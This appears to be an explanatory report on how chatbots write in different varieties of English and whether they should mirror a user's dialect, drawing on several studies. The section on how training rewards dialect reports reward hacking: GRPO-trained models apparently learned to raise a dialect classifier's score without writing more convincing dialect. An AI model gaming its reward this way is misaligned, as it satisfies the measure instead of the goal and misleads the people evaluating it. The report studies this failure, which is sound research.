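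Both methods need a list of phrases to protect, so they don't protect expressions missing from it. They also require control over how the model generates text, which the maker of an email tool may have but an ordinary user doesn't. The closest a user can come is to name the phrases in the instructions, for example by telling the model to leave "kindly" and "do the needful" exactly as written. Navneet and colleagues did not test that wording, and larger models than the ones they tested may follow the general request better.

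### Which features follow an instruction

Spelling and vocabulary are the easiest features to change. When Oh and colleagues used leading models to convert American conversations into eight other national varieties, the models applied spelling and vocabulary rules consistently without changing the meaning. Grammar was much harder. The best models still tended to return to constructions that are acceptable in Standard American English, even when the prompt explicitly told them not to, so the researchers had to apply the grammatical rules one at a time.

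Oh and colleagues found similar results in a separate test. They gave models a conversation and told them to write the next reply in a particular variety. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged each reply's spelling, vocabulary and grammar separately, using native speakers' ratings as a guide. Grammar was the weakest of the three, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family.

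Oh and colleagues warn that this kind of judge is unreliable because models don't know the varieties well. The judge also gave no verdict on replies that weren't coherent English, which made the weaker models look better than they were. Some small models, for example, wrote in Tagalog when the prompt asked for Philippine English.

One likely reason for the difference is that a spelling rule usually calls for a simple swap, such as replacing "color" with "colour" wherever it appears. To use British grammar, a model has to identify where a sentence could take another form, such as "the team are winning" or "have you got a pen?" The American versions are also correct English, so they don't look like mistakes.

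Weak control over grammar may not matter much in a business letter, since few companies want "youse" in a reply to a customer. It matters more for small standard differences such as "at the weekend", because a British reader may notice the American form even when every spelling is right.

Idioms may be the hardest feature to change through instructions, though the evidence is thin. Oh and colleagues left them out of their rules because idioms seldom have an exact equivalent in another variety. In their early trials, models that tried to adapt this kind of cultural material added exaggerated stereotypes or American assumptions.

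### Over-correction

A model can also change too much. When Oh and colleagues asked for Canadian English, models often changed "organize" to "organise", although Canadians normally use the z. For Australian English, a model replaced "eggplant" with the British word "aubergine". Models also frequently used British spelling for Philippine English, which follows American spelling.

In all three cases, the models treated a non-American variety as if it were British. The mistake is serious for a Filipino user, because the American default would have been right and the instruction makes the spelling worse.

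To remove such errors, Oh and colleagues compared the models' changes with native speakers' ratings of how common each form is in the variety. They kept every change that speakers had rated as required, undid every change to a form that speakers never use, and kept some of the changes rated in between. Where no human rating existed, they kept a change only if another model rated it as required.

Even this process turned "full parking lots" into "chockers car parks" in the Australian version of their advice about roadside restaurants. "Car parks" is the ordinary Australian term, but "chockers" is slang and out of place in a model's travel advice. Telling a model to write in a dialect can also lead to stereotyping, as Fleisig and colleagues found with GPT-4.

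### A weak and a specific instruction

These results suggest how to write a better instruction. Suppose that a retailer in Toronto wants a chatbot to answer complaints about late parcels. A weak instruction would be "Use Canadian English." The chatbot might then write "We apologise for the delay" and ask for the customer's "postcode", which are both British forms. A more specific instruction might be:

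> Write in the standard English of Canadian business letters. Use "colour", "centre" and "cheque", but spell "apologize" and "organize" with a z. Write "postal code", not "postcode" or "ZIP code". Our customers are in Canada, so use Canadian dollars and Canadian consumer law. Do not add slang.

With this instruction, the reply is more likely to begin "We apologize for the delay" and ask for a "postal code". The examples cover the spellings where models confuse Canadian with British usage, and the last sentence discourages Canadian slang comparable to "chockers". The instruction also names the country because a reply in Canadian spelling may still not follow Canadian law.

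The specific version still lists only a few words, and a model might wrongly take "centre" as a reason to write "organisation" elsewhere. The retailer could add more examples, but each one gives the model another example to follow. A short list based on the words that appear most often in the company's letters is probably the best compromise.

No published test seems to compare instructions like these two. A simple test would run both instructions on the same few hundred complaints and have Canadians count the non-Canadian forms in the replies, including British ones.

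### Making an instruction last

Chatbot apps let users save an instruction so that they don't have to repeat it. ChatGPT has a custom instructions field, which can hold a preference such as "use British spelling". OpenAI's help article has given conflicting accounts of whether a change to this field applies at once to every chat, including existing ones, or only to future chats. Either way, it applies to chats started after the change.

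ChatGPT can also learn preferences through its memory, which draws on past chats, saved memories and custom instructions. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that memory does not retain every detail. A user can save a preference by starting a message with "Remember that", which OpenAI recommends for information that will matter repeatedly. That would include a preferred variety of English, but custom instructions seem safer because the user controls the exact wording.

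Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* describes instructions for a whole account, separate instructions for each project, and writing styles. The project instructions would suit the Nigerian journalist, who could set up one project for a newspaper in Lagos and another for a magazine in New York.

These pages explain how to save an instruction but give no evidence of how reliably the models follow it. Individual users' complaints that ChatGPT has gone back to writing "color" may well be accurate, but they can't show how often this happens.

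The best recent evidence comes from *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), a general test of instruction following. *SEQUOR* collected 1,446 instructions about form and style, such as "Answer in at most 100 words," from real conversations with chatbots. It then simulated 50-turn conversations with 11 models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and used another model to check every reply.

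When the user gave a single instruction in the first turn, the models' average accuracy had fallen by 26% by the last turn. It fell by 38% with three instructions given together and by 63% with instructions added one after another. Gemini performed best. Its accuracy fell by up to 12% with a single instruction, by 25% with three together and by 40% when they were added one after another.

In a separate validation test, the model that checked the replies wrongly failed about 12% of those that followed the instruction. Such errors would make all the scores too low, but they wouldn't explain a steady decline unless they became more common later in a conversation.

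Canaverde and colleagues did not publish separate results for spelling or varieties of English, so a request for British English might last better or worse than these averages. It may last better because once a model has written several replies with "colour" and "centre", those replies act as examples for the next one. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) found this kind of effect in spoken conversations, where models followed early instructions at least as well in long exchanges as in short ones. But the researchers supplied earlier replies that already followed the instructions. In a real conversation, one reply with "color" could make the next slip more likely.

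A saved instruction may also weaken during a conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues that found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. They suggest that the system prompt loses influence as the conversation grows. Custom instructions could lose influence in the same way if an app puts them at the start of a conversation.

Length is a further problem with companies' system prompts. A retailer's prompt might cover refunds, delivery times, privacy and tone, with "write in Australian English" somewhere in the middle. According to *Instruction Capacity* (2026), even the best model in one study of such prompts followed every part of them less than 30% of the time. The rate for any single rule can be much higher. A model that follows each of 12 independent rules 90% of the time will follow all 12 only 28% of the time (0.9¹²).

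Repeating the instruction often helps. *Instruction Capacity* reports that repeating it at the end of the prompt restored compliance to 90–100% in many cases. Canaverde and colleagues found that accuracy returned to about its first-turn level when the user replaced an old instruction with a new one, but then declined faster than before. A company can repeat the instruction automatically with every customer message. Someone writing a long report could restate it before each chapter, or ask for a final pass that checks only the variety of English.

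*DIAL* (2026) influences the model directly as it writes, applying a requested quality at every token instead of relying on an earlier prompt. When the user made the request only once, the quality still weakened over ten turns, but less than with the alternatives. When the user repeated the request in every turn, combining the method with the prompt worked best.

None of these tests measured how consistently a 2026 model keeps to British or Indian English over a long conversation. The closest evidence is Gemini's result in *SEQUOR*, which suggests that a recent model will usually follow one simple instruction but make more mistakes as the conversation continues. An easy way to check would be to count the British and American spellings in each of 50 replies.

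### Retraining the model

A company that can't get reliable results from a prompt could train the model to write in the variety instead. Painter and colleagues did this for Australian, Indian and Northern British English. They trained models first on the International Corpus of English and then on model answers that a program had rewritten with features of the chosen variety.

Two people familiar with each variety compared replies from the retrained Llama model with replies from a version with ordinary instruction training. Leaving out ties, they judged the retrained model more dialectal in 84% of comparisons for Indian English and 87% for Northern British English. For Australian English, the figure was 48%, no better than chance. The researchers suggest that this is because Australian features are subtler.

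Further training showed how hard it is to specify a dialect. Painter and colleagues gave the model a higher reward when a program detected more dialect features in its replies. Of three training methods, the one with the highest feature count came last when people chose the most dialectal reply. Several varieties share many of the features the program counted, which came from the eWAVE atlas, so a reply could contain plenty of them without sounding as if it came from any particular place. One reply in Northern British English used the regional "me" for "my" in a phrase that otherwise sounded corporate, "decisions that align with me core values".

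Oh and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to choose, from several versions of a reply, the one that matched the user's variety of English. Its accuracy on one-turn conversations rose from about 30% to 90%, higher than the best models without such training. But the training and test conversations came from the same generator, and choosing a suitable reply is easier than writing one.

Neither study shows that retraining works better than a good prompt. Painter and colleagues compared their models with versions that hadn't been asked for a particular variety, and their judges chose the more dialectal reply, which a customer might not prefer. The Toronto retailer can try a better prompt in an afternoon, but it would have to retrain a model separately for each variety and would still need to know which variety to use for each customer.

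## Whether a model should answer in the user's own variety

An Irish user might tell a chatbot that the "hot press", the cupboard where a household keeps its sheets, is a mess. The chatbot could explain how to "organize your linen closet", which is American in spelling and vocabulary. It could also write "organise your hot press", which is Irish in both but keeps standard grammar. A third option is to mirror the user's grammar too, so that a user who wrote about "my sister, who keep dragging me to the movies" would get a reply about "your sister, who keep dragging you".

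The case for one standard is that it is predictable. A company can check it, a learner can look it up in a dictionary, and no user feels imitated. But it disadvantages people who learned a different standard at school.

Local spelling and vocabulary suit users in countries with their own written standard. A reader in Dublin expects "organise", and "hot press" is clearer there than "linen closet". Choosing them requires only the user's country, not their ethnicity or class. But local spelling and vocabulary barely help speakers of African American English, which differs from the American standard more in grammar than in spelling.

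The argument for mirroring a user's grammar is that people do something similar. Communication accommodation theory describes how speakers adjust their speech to match the person they are talking to, often to win approval. A chatbot that did this might seem warmer, and it would treat a stigmatized variety as fit for writing. But *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that people tend to move towards the higher-status variety, and that a speaker who could converge may choose not to. A bank clerk who suddenly adopted a customer's dialect could sound mocking.

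### How much chatbots mirror users now

Kou and colleagues wrote 287 requests in Standard American English and in several other varieties, keeping the content the same. They then measured how much the replies changed with the request:

convergence = difference in dialect between the replies ÷ difference in dialect between the requests

If the British request has 80 percentage points more British spelling than the American one, and the replies differ by 8 points, convergence is 10%. Phrases copied from the request don't count.

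OLMo 2 7B, an open model, converged by 17% for British spelling before post-training and by 6% afterwards. For African American English, its convergence fell from about 2% to almost zero. Five deployed chatbots converged by 9% to 21% for British spelling and by less than 1% for African American English. They converged far more, by 12% to 50%, when the request was in Nigerian Pidgin, perhaps because they treat Pidgin as a separate language and chatbots usually answer in the user's language.

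By default, the post-trained OLMo model produced features of African American English at about 1% of the rate found in authentic text. That rose to 57% when the prompt asked for the user's variety, so lack of ability doesn't explain the low figures.

Kou and colleagues also examined how one stage of post-training, in which models learn from pairs of better and worse replies, changed ten series of open models. After adjusting for how likely each reply already was, they found that in all ten series this stage favored matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American or colloquial Singaporean English. Social prestige may be the reason. But the features tested for the last two varieties were mostly grammar and vocabulary, so the result may show only that models learn to treat spelling differently.

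### What speakers of six varieties preferred

Oh and colleagues asked linguists and native speakers how common each grammatical feature in the eWAVE atlas is in their country and whether a model should use it. They rejected up to 90% of the features for a model's own writing, depending on the variety. For example, all of them said that people commonly use "like" as a filler ("I am, like, really tired") but that a model should not.

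The researchers tested this distinction on speakers of Australian, Indian, Irish, Nigerian, Philippine and Scottish English, using 100 pairs of replies for each variety. One reply in each pair could use any grammatical feature that users might produce, and the other used only features approved for models. Speakers preferred the reply limited to approved features in 80.65% of pairs and the other reply in 4.23%, with no preference in the rest. Irish speakers chose the limited reply in 99% of pairs, but Indian speakers chose it in 53% and had no preference in 41%.

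The instructions may have encouraged these answers. The guidelines for rating features stressed that models should respond "in a grammatically correct manner". In a related comparison, Oh and colleagues told speakers that a model generally shouldn't use nonstandard constructions, even if users do.

The restrained replies also contained some regional grammar. The Australian version of a reply about a road trip began "That there sounds like an exciting adventure!", which few Australians would expect from a travel assistant. Speakers could not choose a reply with only local spelling and vocabulary, or one in plain American English. The result is good evidence that they want less regional grammar than the fullest version contained, but it doesn't show that they want any regional grammar or that they prefer "organise" to "organize".

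### How African American English speakers reacted

Three studies from 2025 asked people who know African American English about chatbots that use it. The largest, *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues, 2025), recruited 498 Black Americans who used the variety and showed them two short videos full of easily missed details. Participants then answered hard questions, such as what color a woman's watch was, with suggestions from a simulated assistant. The assistant used African American English for one video and Standard American English for the other, in varying order.

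The analysis covered the 399 participants who had noticed the difference in dialect. They trusted the standard assistant more, by 0.19 standard deviations. They were also more satisfied with it (0.20), less frustrated by it (0.21), and accepted its suggestions slightly more often (0.12). These effects are small, but the difference was larger (0.44) when participants chose directly between the two assistants. Neither assistant gave them a stronger sense of social presence.

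Participants' comments help explain the result. Some liked the dialect, and one said the assistant's answers "felt more like me talking". Others found it unnatural or disrespectful, or objected to a company programming it without Black developers. Several called the standard assistant clearer or more professional. One thought the dialect assistant didn't know "how to speak proper English", so some of the preference for the standard assistant may reflect the same stigma that critics of the default want to reduce.

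In a parallel experiment, 487 speakers of queer slang showed no overall preference between slang and standard English, so one community's reactions do not reliably predict another's.

In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B rewrite the chatbot's side of 100 conversations in light, medium or heavy African American English. The conversations came from settings such as healthcare, shopping and education. Twelve university students who regularly used the variety rated the results. The standard version scored best on every measure, with especially large leads for trustworthiness and suitability for the role. Heavy dialect, which contained many respellings meant to show pronunciation, scored worst. The raters also noted that most of the models sounded like a young man, although the prompt had specified a middle-aged woman.

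The result changed when eight students rated spoken versions. They gave the highest ratings to an African American voice reading standard English. They also found that voice, when it used light dialect, warmer and more like themselves than a standard voice. A voice can apparently signal a shared background without any change to the wording, although eight raters from one university are too few to settle the matter.

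Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans which variety of English they wanted a language model to use in several situations. For each situation, participants could choose standard English every time, African American English every time, automatic detection, a switch that the user controls, or no preference. Most answers favored either standard English or the switch. Participants leaned towards standard English in formal settings, including email, and were more open to African American English in casual ones.

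Automatic detection was more acceptable for completing text messages than for other uses. That makes sense, because autocomplete writes in the user's name. A person who texts a cousin in African American English may want the suggested words to match, but dislike a bank's chatbot that uses it.

Sandoval and colleagues also had 228 Black Americans judge passages that models had written to continue real interviews and tweets. On a scale from −2 to +2, GPT-4o mini's continuations of interviews scored 1.18 for containing features of African American English, while the speakers' own words scored 0.18. The researchers conclude that models can write the variety about as authentically as people, but a score that far above real speech could mean exaggeration. On average, the judges did not find most of the models' passages mocking, though they leaned slightly towards saying that Llama 3's continuations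 of tweets were.

The survey and the experiments are compatible, because people can prefer standard English from most chatbots and still want the option of another variety. However, none of these studies tested mirroring in the strict sense, because no participant wrote to a chatbot in African American English and received a reply. Basoah and colleagues asked their questions in standard English, and the assistant's suggestions came from ten prepared phrases with the actual answers withheld. In the conversations that Finch and colleagues used, only the chatbot's side was in dialect. A chatbot is probably more jarring when it uses a dialect the user hasn't used than when it replies in the user's own.

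### How training rewards dialect

Painter and colleagues trained three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B, on 18 Englishes and then on answers in Australian, Indian or Northern British English. For the last stage, they compared three methods. DPO learns from pairs in which the dialect answer is the better one and the standard answer the worse. GRPO and GSPO have the model write four replies to each prompt, score them, and make the higher-scoring ones more likely. They use this formula:

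reward = 0.8 × dialect score + 0.1 × first meaning score + 0.1 × second meaning score

For the dialect score, a classifier estimates the probability that each feature on a list appears in the reply. The list has 20 features for Australian English, 30 for Northern British and 38 for Indian. The program adds up the probabilities, adds 1 and takes the logarithm, so each extra feature raises the score less than the one before. Increasing the sum of the probabilities from 0 to 3 raises the score as much as increasing it from 3 to 15. The two meaning scores measure how close the reply is in meaning to a reference answer.

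The program converts each score to a number of standard deviations above or below the average, then combines them with a weight of 0.8 for dialect and 0.1 for each of the two meaning scores. A reply that is one standard deviation above average for dialect and one below on both meaning scores gets 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.1, or 0.6, while an average reply gets 0. A model can therefore score higher by giving up some meaning for dialect.

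This last stage barely changes scores on tests of understanding. The Llama model trained for Indian English classified the sentiment of dialect texts correctly 81.5% of the time before the last stage, and between 81.0% and 82.6% after it, depending on the method. The methods differed more in how dialectal their replies were. When annotators picked the most dialectal of three replies, one from each method, they chose DPO's half the time for Indian English and 52% of the time for Northern British English, compared with the third expected by chance.

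GRPO, the training stage that pushed hardest for dialect features, got the highest dialect scores from the classifier in all three model families, but annotators didn't consistently find its replies more dialectal than the same model's replies before this final stage. A separate analysis that didn't use the reward found that GRPO produced the fewest recognizable dialect markers in Llama and Qwen. The models had probably learned to score well on the classifier rather than to write more convincing dialect.

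Human annotators judged only Llama's replies. For Australian English, the two annotators' agreement was close to zero, and the winning method, GSPO, got only 36% of the votes.

### Training a model to match without overshooting

Mirroring also requires a model to use about as much dialect as the user does, and none when the user writes standard English. Kou and colleagues tried to teach this with preference pairs. When the user writes in dialect, the preferred reply uses dialect features about as often as the user does, and the rejected reply is either entirely standard or has dialect in every sentence. When the user writes standard English, the preferred reply is the standard one.

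In an OLMo model with one billion parameters, this training raised convergence on features absent from the training pairs from 0.2% to 17.6%, and the model used almost no dialect in replies to users of standard English. Training on simpler pairs that always rewarded dialect raised convergence to only 4.5%, and the model used about one dialect feature per 175 words in replies to users of standard English.

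The method still failed three of the five criteria that the researchers set in advance. Replies in colloquial Singaporean English used the trained features 79% as densely as the user did, but replies in African American English used them only 17% as densely. The model also kept using some dialect when the user added "Please answer in Standard English", which is a serious fault in a method meant to give people a choice. On the larger Qwen3 8B, convergence rose by 1.7 points, short of the two-point target.

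### Why the gains shrink on natural text

Oh and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on synthetic conversations, which raised its score from about 30% to 90% on their own one-turn tests but only from 38.9% to 58.3% on natural text. Part of the difference is that the one-turn score includes choosing suitable replies, while the natural test covers only naming the variety. The gap remains when the task is the same, since the model's accuracy at naming the variety in synthetic conversations rose from 33% to 91%, averaged over all lengths.

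Dialect markers also appear less regularly in real speech than in the rule-based synthetic conversations. Scoring was stricter on natural text, because only the country where the recording was made counted as correct, while any variety that fit a synthetic conversation was accepted.

Strict marking seems to lower the model's measured accuracy a good deal. In 64% of its errors on natural text after training, the model named a closely related variety, such as British instead of Australian, compared with 13% before. If all of those answers counted as correct, accuracy would be about 85% after training and 47% before. Some were surely real mistakes, so a fair figure after training lies between the strict score of 58% and 85%.

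Training the model to choose suitable replies improved its ability to name the variety by 16 to 20 points on one-turn conversations, but training it only to name the variety made it about 11 points worse at choosing replies. A company that wants better replies therefore can't rely on improving detection alone.

### National models and localized products

A model's country of origin is a poor predictor of the English it writes. Britain's StableLM 2 answered mostly in American English, and India's Sarvam-M gave generic suggestions.

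Localized products, such as the Singapore and India versions of English that Apple added, could still help, because the user or device supplies the country and the model doesn't have to infer it. They would help more if the setting changed vocabulary and phrasing as well as spelling.

### Guessing, asking or offering a setting

A chatbot that automatically mirrors users first has to identify their variety, and even the best models in Oh and colleagues' tests were right only about 70% of the time. On natural text, the trained Qwen model labeled 49% of Australian conversations British and 59% of Irish ones Scottish. Mistaking Australian English for British would do little harm if the model matched only spelling, but if it matched grammar, Irish users would easily notice that they were getting replies in Scottish English.

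Mistakes are even more likely for varieties that rarely appear in chats. In the preference data used to train OLMo 2 7B, fewer than 1% of prompts triggered Kou and colleagues' dialect detectors. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 messages are in African American English, and a detector flags 90% of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would flag 90 messages correctly and 198 wrongly. If the model answered every flagged message in African American English, more than two-thirds of those replies would go to people who hadn't used it.

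Even a correct guess about a user's dialect can cause trouble. Painter and colleagues warn that others could misuse dialect-sensitive models to infer where people come from or which group they belong to. If an app stored its guess, later answers could depend on it, and models have linked African American English with negative traits and lower-status jobs. The user might never learn that the app had made a guess. The survey by Sandoval and colleagues also shows that people who write in a dialect don't necessarily want replies in it.

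Asking users which variety they want avoids most of these problems, but a question about dialect at the start of every chat would be tiresome. It could also insult speakers of stigmatized varieties if the app asked only some users. A setting that everyone can see singles nobody out, but many people never look for settings.

The best approach probably depends on the feature of language. A model can follow a user's spelling without guessing where the user is from. If someone writes "colour", the model can write either "organise" or "organize", since British English accepts both, but "color" would be a needless change. Vocabulary is a little riskier because a word like "hot press" is clear in Ireland but puzzling in Australia, so the model should use a local word only if the user has used it or named the country.

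A model should use regional grammar only on request, because this is where a wrong guess offends most and the evidence of demand is weakest. Users should also be able to limit the request easily to particular kinds of writing. Someone who wants African American English in texts to a cousin may want standard English in a cover letter, and a single account-wide setting would not suit both.
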